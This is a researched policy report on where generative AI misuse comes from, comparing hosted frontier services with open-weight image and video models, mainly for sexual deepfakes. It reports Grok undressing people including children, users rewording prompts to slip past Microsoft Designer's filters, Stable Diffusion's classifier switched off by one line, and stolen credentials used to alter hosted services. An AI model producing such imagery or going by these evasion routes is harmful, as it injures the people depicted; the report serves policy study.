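# Where generative AI misuse has come from: frontier services or widely available open models

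## What is being compared, and how misuse is traced to a model

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large collections of text, images, sound or computer code and produces new material of the same kind. Examples include ChatGPT, a chatbot run by the company OpenAI, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. Most people use these systems for ordinary purposes, but others have used them to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, to make child sexual abuse material, to imitate a relative's voice and ask for money, and to write malicious software or break into computers.

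It is often hard to tell which models people misused. They may have relied mainly on the most advanced models, which a handful of companies run on their own servers, or on later, cheaper models that people can download or reach through services with few restrictions.

The answer matters for how laws are designed. Some rules use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the gaps in such rules, notes that they don't count the computing a model uses after training. A training threshold applies to the first developer to reach a capability, because being first usually takes the largest training run, but it does little about a small company that reaches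 the same capability three years later for a hundredth of the cost.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored computing clusters and the models that people can train below the threshold stay harmless. They may not stay harmless, because algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute needed for a given capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this as the main structural threat to such rules, and quotes the researcher Sara Hooker as saying that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work *Beyond Training* summarises, found four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying under the threshold. A developer can train a smaller existing model further, reuse parts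 of other models, expand a model, or use more computation when the model answers instead of when it learns.

Compute thresholds have persisted despite these objections because regulators can measure compute fairly reliably, estimate it before a model exists, and check it with data centre operators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges these advantages but advises against using training compute alone, partly because it doesn't reflect how a model reaches its users. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, similarly concluded from more than 200 recorded incidents that harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capability. Those incidents involve AI of every kind, including search rankings and shop recommendations, so they cannot establish whether the same is true of generative models.

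### Frontier, hosted and safeguarded

"Frontier" and "open" describe different properties, so a model can be both or neither, although people who argue about misuse often treat the two as opposites.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, usually the product of a very large training run. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far behind the frontier in late 2026. The label also depends on what the model produces, since image, speech and language models need very different amounts of compute. The best image generator of its year can fall far below a compute threshold that lawmakers set with language models in mind.

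A hosted model stays on a company's servers and users send requests to it, so the company can refuse requests, keep logs and ban users. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, and anyone can download them, run them privately and alter them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes seven levels of access. At the most closed level, no outsider can use the model. With chat applications, access through code (an API) and paid customisation, the company keeps the weights. The remaining levels range from downloadable weights to the release of the training data and code as well. For most models called "open source", developers release only the weights. The weights are enough for misuse, and developers cannot recall them.

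A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use. For the leading closed models, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists a combination of special training, classifiers that screen content, and enforcement of the company's use policy. Some safeguards can be built into the weights, so a downloaded copy includes them. A developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns certain things, or train the model to refuse. Content filters and account bans run on the company's servers, so they don't apply to a downloaded copy. Open-weight and closed models can both have safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues point out, but users can remove them far more easily from an open-weight model.

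None of the three properties implies another. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidance published by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, treats models that are both open-weight and close to the frontier as a separate class. An early example was R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and which matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. The lag between a capability's first appearance in any model and its first appearance in an open-weight one is now short. Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at only several months.

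Hosted services do not always refuse harmful requests either. According to Techdirt, Grok, the hosted assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs on request, including children, around the turn of 2026. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites a test in which researchers asked 155 face-swap services to put a face on a nude body, and 70 per cent complied. An open-weight release can also come with serious precautions. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it reported that versions it had deliberately trained for harm did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

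Open models are not always easy to use. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so the risk of misuse comes mostly from well-resourced groups. By contrast, a person can specialise an image generator with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that takes a few pictures and an ordinary home computer to make.

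### How capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple formal model of why a capability appears first at one kind of developer and later at others. It begins with money. A developer invests i dollars in computing. Hardware price performance, f_h, converts the dollars into a budget of b operations, so b = f_h(i). Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the operations into performance p, so p = f_a(b), where performance means something directly measurable, such as accuracy on a test set. Substituting the first expression into the second gives:

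p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

The combined function, f_c, describes how efficiently investment becomes performance. Chips deliver more operations per dollar each year, and better algorithms need fewer operations, so f_c(i) rises over time for every i.

When AI development becomes more efficient, reaching a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same improvement also produces the performance effect, which is that a given investment achieves higher performance, for the richest developer as well as for everyone else. Smaller developers can therefore catch up with last year's best model without catching up with the leader.

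The paper's main example is image recognition. Training a program to label pictures from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a drop of at least 200-fold. Two separate trends in the paper roughly account for this drop. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and the computation needed for that accuracy halved every nine months, which together would cut the cost about 160-fold over four years. Language models also became cheaper to train. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported the same performance for a tenth of the price.

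The paper follows three kinds of developer to show what this means for dangerous capabilities: large investors who push the frontier, secondary companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or small groups. At first, nobody can train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, large investors become able to, then secondary companies, then individuals. By the time individuals can, large investors have more capable models. If X is dangerous, large investors therefore encounter it before the others do.

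This prediction is about where a capability appears. It doesn't establish which model people will misuse, because misuse also requires access, a motive, and safeguards that are missing or can be bypassed. A company's model can have a dangerous capability for a year without anyone outside the company using it to cause harm. The company may also not know that the capability exists. Pilz and colleagues expect that some dangerous capabilities will be discovered only after a model is widely available.

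The model also rests on assumptions that its inventors relax, including that performance can keep improving in useful ways. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress there hardly matters. At such a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so the leaders lose their advantage. This plausibly applies to fake photographs, because once a picture passes for real, a better generator adds little for the person abusing it, while every fall in cost gives more people access. Hacking looks different because attackers have to beat defenders who are also improving, so a small lead in ability could still matter a great deal.

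A second assumption is that developers use only what they train themselves. But a person with no training budget can rent a leading model through a hosted service, or download one whose maker has released the weights. Once the weights are released, nobody has to wait for the slow decline in cost that the equations describe. Someone who stole the weights wouldn't have to wait either, though as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft. Retraining a downloaded model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train the original.

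Investment in AI rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest companies, which also keep more of their methods secret than they used to. Both trends widen the leaders' advantage. But some dangerous capabilities may need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, and tools like it could be relevant to designing biological weapons.

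Pilz and colleagues argue that overseeing the developers that invest the most addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", and that the period before a capability spreads can be used to test it, share information and build defences. On this view, a compute threshold is most useful as a source of warning, but if capabilities spread within several months, there is little time to act.

### Three meanings of "origin"

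To say that a harm "came from" a frontier or open model can mean at least three things. Suppose that in 2025 a pupil makes a naked picture of a classmate with a "nudify" website that runs an altered copy of Stable Diffusion.

One meaning concerns who first had the capability. Researchers and large developers pioneered it well before the website appeared. Hoffmann dates image generators to around 2017 and notes that incidents with pornographic content surged only after nudify apps became widely available online. The model of Pilz, Heim and Brown makes predictions about origin in this sense.

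Where misuse came from can also mean the system that produced the picture, which in the example is the altered open-weight model together with the website that offers it. Mai and colleagues distinguish a tool, which a user runs directly, from a service, which somebody else runs, and both from the underlying model. The nudify site is a hosted service that uses an open-weight model. Other products are wrappers, which pass their users' requests to a company's model, often with changed instructions, so an apparently independent criminal product may be a well-known hosted model under another name. Sometimes no single component is responsible, as when an ordinary photo-editing model and a LoRA of one person's face are each harmless alone but produce abusive images when someone combines them.

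The remaining meaning is counterfactual: the harm would not have happened without that system. If the classmate's harasser could easily have found a dozen similar sites, closing this one would probably have changed nothing for the classmate. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) base their framework for judging open models on this kind of comparison. They assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with existing technology. Others use the term uplift for how much more harm a person can do with a model than with the other means available. Kapoor and Bommasani reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models.

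The counterfactual answer depends on what is removed. Removing one nudify site in 2025 would make little difference, but removing the base model that most such sites are built on, before anyone had copied it, might have made a large one. Bengio and colleagues make the related point that each new open model may add only a small and apparently acceptable risk over the last one, but these risks can accumulate into a large total.

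Much of the disagreement about open models arises because people switch between these meanings without saying so. A person can consistently believe that frontier companies invented the relevant abilities, that open models produced most of the harmful images, and that no particular model made much difference. Records of misuse are mostly evidence of which system produced the output. They provide little evidence of what would have happened without that system, which takes experiments or comparisons with a time before it existed.

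### How investigators connect a harm to a model

The most direct evidence comes from companies that run hosted services. They can detect a malicious request as it arrives, connect it with an account, and block the result. Such cases sometimes reach court. Police have arrested a number of people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material and, according to Techdirt, the social network X had itself reported some of them. A company's records can thus establish which model answered which user, but Tse and colleagues note that even a company that controls its model has only a narrow view of what people do with the output. Outsiders learn only what the company publishes or a court obtains.

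Investigators can also try to trace a picture to a model by examining the file, as analysts do at hotlines that collect reports of child sexual abuse material, such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. An image may carry a watermark (a faint signal its generator embedded) or metadata (information that software stores with the picture). Mai and colleagues caution that this method often fails, because people who share such images rarely disclose how they made them and studies disagree on whether retraining a model removes its watermark. A seized device is more informative. If police find a watermarked picture on it, the watermark identifies the model, and other evidence on the device can help show whether the owner made the picture or only downloaded it.

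Evidence also comes from offender forums, where members exchange manuals and recommend software. The research that Mai and colleagues review suggests that these members concentrate on a few favourite models and tools. Sites that host models for download also provide download counts, sample images, and statements of which base model a variant came from. All this is good evidence of what a community prefers, but it is of little use for tracing any one image. Uploaders can falsify much of it, and it disappears when they move to private channels.

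The last type of source is the incident database, which collects public reports, mostly from the press. The best known are the AI Incident Database; the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC); and a monitor that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles automatically. Their coverage is broader than that of any company or hotline, but they contain little information about origin because, as Hoffmann explains, outside observers generally cannot tell which model underlies the system in an incident. Often observers cannot even tell whether somebody misused a general model or built one for the purpose.

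### What the incident studies counted

In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google made an early attempt to count misuse. They gathered media reports from January 2023 to March 2024, using a private tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, and a manual keyword search. After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, they had 191 cases, which they sorted by tactic, apparent goal and type of output.

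Nearly nine in ten cases exploited the systems' ordinary capabilities and required little technical skill. Impersonation was the most frequent tactic, mainly with cloned voices and fake video. Attacks on the AI systems themselves were nearly all demonstrations by researchers, and only two occurred in the real world. The most common goal was to sway public opinion, at 27%, followed by making money from products and services (21%) and by scams and fraud (18%). Cyberattacks accounted for about 1%.

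These figures predate AI agents that can carry out long programming tasks on their own, so they can't be used to estimate how much hacking people do with AI today. The search terms may also have affected the result, because they included general words like "deepfake" and the names of well-known products such as GPT, Claude, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, but no names of nudify apps or voice-cloning companies. The published counts do not separate hosted systems from open-weight ones.

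*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) had a broader scope. The Carnegie Mellon University team combined the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository and manually selected the 499 incidents that involved generative AI. They left out the OECD monitor because no person reviews its entries. Two researchers practised together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and resolved every disagreement through discussion. For each incident they recorded the type of output, who was harmed and how, and every failure that contributed. Where a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, they coded the worst plausible outcome, so the study should not serve as a measure of severity.

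Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents (about 40%), more than any other failure, followed by problematic data collection (86), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80) and false statements by the AI (56). The output was text in 219 incidents, images in 93, video in 76, audio in 49, and more than one of these in 62. Malicious use was the most common failure for every type of output except text.

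Li and colleagues recorded a failed safety feature in only 13 incidents and specially written prompts that successfully tricked the model in 19. Even if all 32 were also cases of malicious use, more than 160 malicious incidents would have no recorded broken safeguard. In those incidents, there may have been no safeguard to break, the request may have looked innocent, or press reports may have left the step out. For sexual images, whenever the researchers could identify the nudification tool, it was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. This is the clearest link between a harm and a type of model in either study, but it holds only for the identified tools.

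### Who can see what

Neither study claims to measure how common misuse is. Li and colleagues warn that sensational and familiar stories, especially deepfake impersonations, are probably over-represented. Marchal and colleagues expect covert operations to go unreported in the press. Some fraud is also missed because people who lose money to voice-cloning scams are often too embarrassed to report them.

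Misuse is also easier to detect on hosted models, which biases the comparison with open ones. A company that runs a model can search its logs for offenders and publish a report about them, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot. Z.AI, which releases open-weight models, acknowledges in a framework written with Concordia AI that after release a developer can neither monitor how people use the model nor trace a particular abuse back to its source. If a criminal runs a downloaded model on a private computer, there may be no log outside that computer. A long list of incidents on hosted services may therefore mean that those services attract misuse, or only that their operators were monitoring for it.

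This distorts the record more for some kinds of misuse than for others. Sexual images and cloned voices reach other people, so people can discover the harm even when the model stays unknown. Malicious code written with a private model looks like any other code, and a victim of the attack may never learn that AI was involved. Missing cases are likely to be most numerous where open models help with text and code, so the scarcity of press reports about such cases is weak evidence that they are rare.

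Official totals can mislead in the opposite direction. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material, counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 jump is little evidence of a surge in AI-made abuse images, because 1.1 million of that year's reports came from Amazon, which had been scanning pictures and videos from the public web before training its own models on them. A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) relayed Amazon's statement that none of its 380,000 reports from the first half of the year concerned AI-generated material. Amazon puts its full-year total at 1,098,047 and, after human review, judged 99.60% of these to be false positives, which leaves about 4,400.

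Among the rest, NCMEC lists more than 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material, about one in 200 of the headline total, and more than 30,000 reports of users attempting to generate it. These counts depend on someone detecting the user and filing a report. A company can do that for its own service, but nobody routinely does it for a model on a home computer.

Surveys of victims avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on a company's logs or a journalist's interest. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. But such a survey cannot show which model made the images, because the people depicted seldom have any way of knowing.

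## Sexual deepfakes of adults made with open image and video models

People were making sexual deepfakes for about five years before any large developer had a model that could generate a convincing photograph from a text prompt. Below, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images or video of real adults made with AI without their consent.

The early tools came largely from hobbyists. Pasting a face onto a naked body was already possible in Photoshop with patience, but from 2017 online communities shared free programs that did the work with machine learning. Face-swapping software such as DeepFaceLab put a chosen face on a performer in an existing video. DeepNude, a 2019 app, turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. It worked only on women because its training pictures showed only women, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’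 Tools Ecosystem* (2026).

Face swapping took considerable skill. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that only a small number of people could do it and that they mainly targeted female celebrities. The general image generators of the time were little help to them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes those generators as hard to steer and their pictures as often visibly fake.

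Hobbyists were the first to make sexual deepfakes, using small programs built for a single purpose. This does not fit well with the model of Pilz, Heim and Brown, in which the largest investors reach a dangerous capability first. The large image models of 2022 made such deepfakes far easier to produce and extended them to almost any scene a user could describe.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

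In April 2022 OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which generated near-photographic images from written descriptions. Four months later Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which had similar abilities. The developers released the two models in opposite ways, so comparing them is close to a natural experiment.

OpenAI first used classifiers to remove sexual and violent pictures from the training data. The filter was deliberately cautious and removed about 5% of the data, including many harmless pictures, The Decoder reported. To check the filter's effect, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, a predecessor of DALL-E 2, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The copy trained on filtered data produced significantly less explicit material.

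OpenAI ran further safeguards on its servers. It rejected uploaded photographs that contained realistic faces, along with attempts to create the likeness of a public figure. Users had to register, verify an email address and state what they intended to do, and the company could suspend them. OpenAI also expanded access slowly. According to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), published on 18 May, users had made more than 3 million images and the company was about to admit up to 1,000 new people a week. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system had flagged 0.05% of those images and that reviewers judged 30% of the flagged images to be violations. That is about 450 images across all kinds of forbidden content, excluding any the system missed.

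Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights on 22 August 2022. A week later, the programmer Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that it was similar to DALL-E, with the crucial difference that "they released the whole thing". The release included a licence, a user agreement and a classifier that blocked sexual output, but anyone running the model at home could ignore the terms and turn off the classifier by changing a line of code. The model was trained on data from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images that included a substantial amount of pornography. According to the trade publication ActuIA, the model leaked before its official release, and users of the anonymous message board 4chan made nude images with it.

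At first people mostly used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of celebrities, whom the model could already depict because they appeared in its training data. Other developers soon made it possible to depict people who did not. DreamBooth, a technique published in September 2022, could train a model to reproduce a new face from three to five photographs. Inpainting let a user select part of a real picture, such as the clothing, and have the model redraw it. Volunteers released versions trained on pornography and built simple interfaces for people who could not program.

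Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make NCII of particular people at scale, although researchers later got some sexual images past its filters. Derivatives of the first Stable Diffusion models became standard tools for making NCII.

The difference in outcome is large, but open weights are only one possible cause. The models also differed in their training data, how many people could use them, and whether users could fine-tune them to generate a new face. The evidence is also uneven, because most of what outsiders know about misuse of DALL-E 2 comes from OpenAI.

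Stability AI's later releases help separate these causes, because the weights stayed open while the data changed. The company filtered adult pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified versions of each generation on Civitai, a website for sharing image models, and how many of them were tagged for sexual content.

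| Generation | First release | Sexual variants on Civitai | Sexual variants per non-sexual variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | August 2022 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | November 2022 | 186 | 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | July 2023 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Sexual variants fell about 200-fold from the first generation to the second. The ratios in the last column imply that non-sexual variants also fell, by about 80-fold, so most of the drop occurred because few people adopted the second generation for any purpose. Some users wrote that they had abandoned it because it could not make sexual images. Fortune (2022) reported that users also complained that changes unrelated to the filter had made it harder to depict celebrities and imitate named artists. The filter probably reduced sexual use, but the raw counts exaggerate its effect.

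Users did not have to switch to the filtered model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that more than two years later, people were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest general site for sharing AI models. Stability AI also appears to have resumed training on sexual images when it made SDXL, though its technical report is unclear on this point.

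### From the developer to the user

Several parties usually handle an open model before someone uses it to make a sexual deepfake of a classmate or colleague. The developer trains the model and publishes the weights. A hosting platform, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, stores the files and makes them easy to find. Other people download the model, train it further on pornography or on one person's face, and upload the result, which someone else may modify again. The operator of a nudify app installs one of these versions on a server and adds a web page and a way to pay. The user uploads a photograph and gets back a fake nude of the person in it. People with a good graphics card and some patience can run the model at home instead.

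Using data up to December 2024, Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Nearly all of them produced realistic pictures of a named person. Together they had been downloaded almost 15 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five were LoRAs. According to tutorials and model descriptions, making a LoRA took as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Some of the people depicted were obscure, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

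A small group of accounts uploaded many of the deepfake models. Of the about 2,800 accounts that had uploaded any, half had done so only once, while one had uploaded 975. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a higher-quality open image model. By December, 44% of new Flux LoRAs on Civitai depicted identifiable people. In a separate sample of Flux and Stable Diffusion models that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% of the 2,083 deepfake models depicted women.

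These figures count models that can generate images of a real person, and many of those images may be innocent. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). The tags probably understate sexual use. Civitai banned suggestive depictions of real people but applied the ban to the sample pictures on a model's page, not to what the model could produce, so uploaders had a reason to avoid sexual tags. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the platforms' data cannot show how much non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) people made.

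Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment processors and new regulations. Users organised to save more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. Cui and colleagues later followed the links that 4chan users shared. Almost all the openly sexual models were hosted on one archive site, and the original platforms had deleted 63% of the models shared there. Takedowns made the models harder to find by chance, but people who knew where to look could still get them.

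#### Nudify apps

The apps at the end of the chain need no skill to use. *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), a report for the research company Graphika, identified 34 providers whose websites drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. It also identified 52 Telegram groups that gave access to such services and together had at least a million users. Posts on Reddit and X with referral links to the services rose from 1,280 in 2022 to more than 32,100 in the first nine months of 2023.

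Later counts are higher, but they aren't comparable enough to show a trend. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 31 sites with 20.7 million visits in May 2025. Its 2026 survey found 181 sites, with an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The newer survey had a wider scope, including face-swap, photo-editing and clothes-changing tools that would make sexual images of real people. Its ten largest sites had 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. The publication Indicator, which keeps its own list of leading nudify sites, counted just over 10 million visits to ten of them in October 2025, up 4% in six months. These two top-ten totals are only months apart but differ fivefold, so the totals depend heavily on which sites the researchers include. Visit counts also don't reliably show how many images people made.

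Prices are clearer evidence of wider access. According to Lakatos, they started at $1.99 for one credit in 2023. By 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that images typically cost 10 to 50 cents each, usually after a few free ones. This is an example of the access effect, except that the person who benefits never trains or even installs a model.

Lakatos judged that the industry grew mainly because open-source image models let many providers produce realistic images cheaply. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue likewise describes nudify tools as typically built on Stable Diffusion or Flux, and Li and colleagues found that every nudification tool they could identify used an open model. None of this is an audit of the 181 sites, though. Operators rarely have a reason to disclose their model, and some sites could be using a company's hosted model.

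The operators also do the marketing. *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a 2026 Graphika report by Patane, describes a network of about 45,000 probably automated X accounts that had promoted a single nudify service since April 2025. Other promoters planted advertising files on university and government websites so that the files would rank highly in search results.

### Wan 2.x and sexual video

Realistic video generators arrived about two years after Stable Diffusion. OpenAI's Sora, Google's Veo and Runway's Gen-4 are hosted, while the Wan 2.x models from the Chinese company Alibaba have open weights. Kamachee and colleagues studied which open video models people used for sexual content.

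The researchers selected every general-purpose video generator that dated from 2024 or later and that Hugging Face users had downloaded over 10,000 times during the month before 8 October 2025. This gave them ten families, counting all versions and derivatives of a model as one. They then checked more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups for places where a search would return a usable count, and chose six large Reddit forums (three sexual and three general), Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's models.

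The researchers searched each Reddit forum for each model's name and counted the results. On Civitai and the archive, they counted models with the sexual-content filter off, then subtracted the count with it on to get the number of sexual models. They counted Civitai's videos separately, using three explicit search words to find the sexual ones. In each setting, they calculated each model family's share of the total for all ten families.

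Wan 2.x accounted for 40% of the hits on the sexual forums and 16% on the general ones. It accounted for 62% of the sexual models on Civitai and the archive, and 41% of the other models there. It also accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai.

The last figure partly reflects Wan's general popularity on Civitai, where it also accounted for 91% of non-sexual videos. On the sexual forums, Stable Video Diffusion, an open model from Stability AI, ranked ahead of Wan with 46% of the search hits, though a hit can be a question or complaint about a model with no video attached. Kamachee and colleagues also name HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately sexual in use, but each was so on only one of the three measures. Apart from a side check on xAI's hosted Grok, the study compares open models only with one another, so it cannot show that they produce more sexual video than hosted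 ones do.

The larger difficulty is that not all sexual content is non-consensual. Much AI pornography shows invented people, and some shows adults who agreed to it. Kamachee and colleagues assumed that a model's share of sexual material roughly tracks its share of NCII, partly because searching for NCII would have raised legal and ethical problems.

Cui and colleagues collected 41 days of posts, from January to March 2026, on a 4chan board where users post a photograph of someone and ask others to make sexual images of that person. Using automated classifiers and some manual checks, they identified 15,902 images and 8,203 videos as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). They then used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each one. The detector attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to HunyuanVideo, the next most common. It attributed 42.4% of the images to the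 Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux.

Wan therefore still leads when the measure changes from sexual video to apparently non-consensual video. Stable Video Diffusion had led on the sexual Reddit forums, but a few months later it could have made at most 7.3% of the 4chan videos, so search hits are an unreliable guide to any one model.

The 4chan figures are also incomplete. The researchers excluded pictures in which only the clothing had changed, which is what nudify apps produce, because the detector could not reliably attribute them. The study also missed images that people made through those apps or shared in private groups. It supports the claim that open models dominate among people who make NCII themselves and post it publicly, but it is much weaker evidence about people who pay nudify sites.

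It also shows a change in who is at risk. Celebrities were the target in 44% of the material and private individuals in 56%, and three-quarters of the requests concerned private individuals. A LoRA needs a set of photographs, which is easier to find for a celebrity than for a private individual, while Wan can animate a single picture. The detector's results fit this explanation. It attributed 36% of the celebrity images to SDXL, for which users share many celebrity LoRAs, but only 18% of the other images. Wan's share was higher for videos of private individuals than for those of celebrities.

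### Could developers have foreseen it?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that these patterns were predictable. In their view, developers "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm" when they train a realistic video model without effectively filtering out sexual material, add no adequate safeguards afterwards and publish the weights. Hosting platforms amplify the harm when they fail to look for and remove models designed for NCII.

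There is strong reason to call this misuse foreseeable, since by 2025 every developer of a video model could see what had happened with Stable Diffusion. Yet when Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for the ten model families, they found almost nothing about NCII beyond licence terms. No developer reported testing what its model could do once retrained for sexual content, although people misuse open models by retraining them this way. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply.

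It is harder to establish that this misuse is "mitigatable". Alibaba reported in a single sentence that it had filtered Wan's training data for sexual content, but Wan still became the leading model for sexual video. The filter may have been weak, or retraining may have easily undone its effect. Alibaba has published too little for outsiders to tell. Researchers have also tried to remove a model's ability to generate sexual content after training. One method withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images, but most are still easy to defeat.

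Kamachee and colleagues argue that a careful developer can still reduce misuse after careless ones have released their models, because making misuse less convenient deters some people even if it remains possible. This is their reply to what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that one developer's precautions achieve little by that point. They cite research on digital piracy, in which removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, and they note that many perpetrators of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) are teenagers with little technical skill.

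That reply works better for some links in the chain than for others. A teenager on a nudify site never encounters the model's safeguards. The site's operator only has to defeat them once to serve every user, or can keep using an older model. Search engines, app stores and payment companies are better placed to deter casual users. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could easily find nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores, and by June the same searches no longer returned them. Safeguards on a new model matter most when it can do something that no earlier open model did well. That was arguably true of Stable Diffusion in 2022 and Wan in 2025, but it is much less true of a new image generator today.

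State laws differ in whom they hold responsible. As Mai and colleagues describe it, a Minnesota law prohibits services from letting users nudify a picture of an identifiable person but exempts tools that require substantial skill from the user, so it doesn't cover most developers of base models. A 2025 Arkansas law lets the state sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer had no reasonable safeguards.

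Stricter safeguards also restrict people who harm nobody. Drawing a consenting adult naked takes nearly the same ability as drawing a non-consenting one, so a filter can't remove one ability without removing the other. Kamachee and colleagues accept that consensual sexual uses exist and that some jurisdictions may protect them as free expression. In *CSA partners from around the world join forces* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation and its partners call for a universal ban on nudify tools and see "no positive use case" for them. The two positions are partly compatible, since a ban on apps that undress photographs would leave general models able to make other sexual images.

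Open weights also let outside researchers study a model's safety, and they prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. For these reasons, Kamachee and colleagues do not regard open-weight models as harmful on balance. They think developers and platforms could substantially reduce NCII without a ban on powerful open-weight models.

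## Sexual images made with company-run services, including Grok

Some non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) comes from company-run services rather than open-weight models, including the largest burst of sexual deepfakes that anyone has counted. Around New Year 2026, Grok, the assistant that xAI runs on its own servers, posted an estimated three million sexualised images to the social network X in 11 days. Users did not have to download a model or find a nudify site, and xAI could have refused every request.

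### Two earlier cases at Microsoft

In January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X, where one post drew more than 45 million views before X suspended the account that posted it. The news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members recommended Designer, a free Microsoft tool built on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Designer had filters for names and sexual content, but members shared ways to word requests so that the filters missed them. Microsoft replied that it could not reproduce the explicit images and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters, but it still tightened them. Microsoft has not published its logs, so the evidence linking the images to Designer is mainly what the group's members wrote to one another.

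In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a Virginia federal court. In a statement the following February, Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit said members had collected login credentials that customers had left exposed online. They used these to enter the customers' accounts on Microsoft's AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold access with instructions for making forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Stolen credentials weaken account bans, one of the main safeguards of a hosted service, because the banned account belongs to a customer and not to the thieves.

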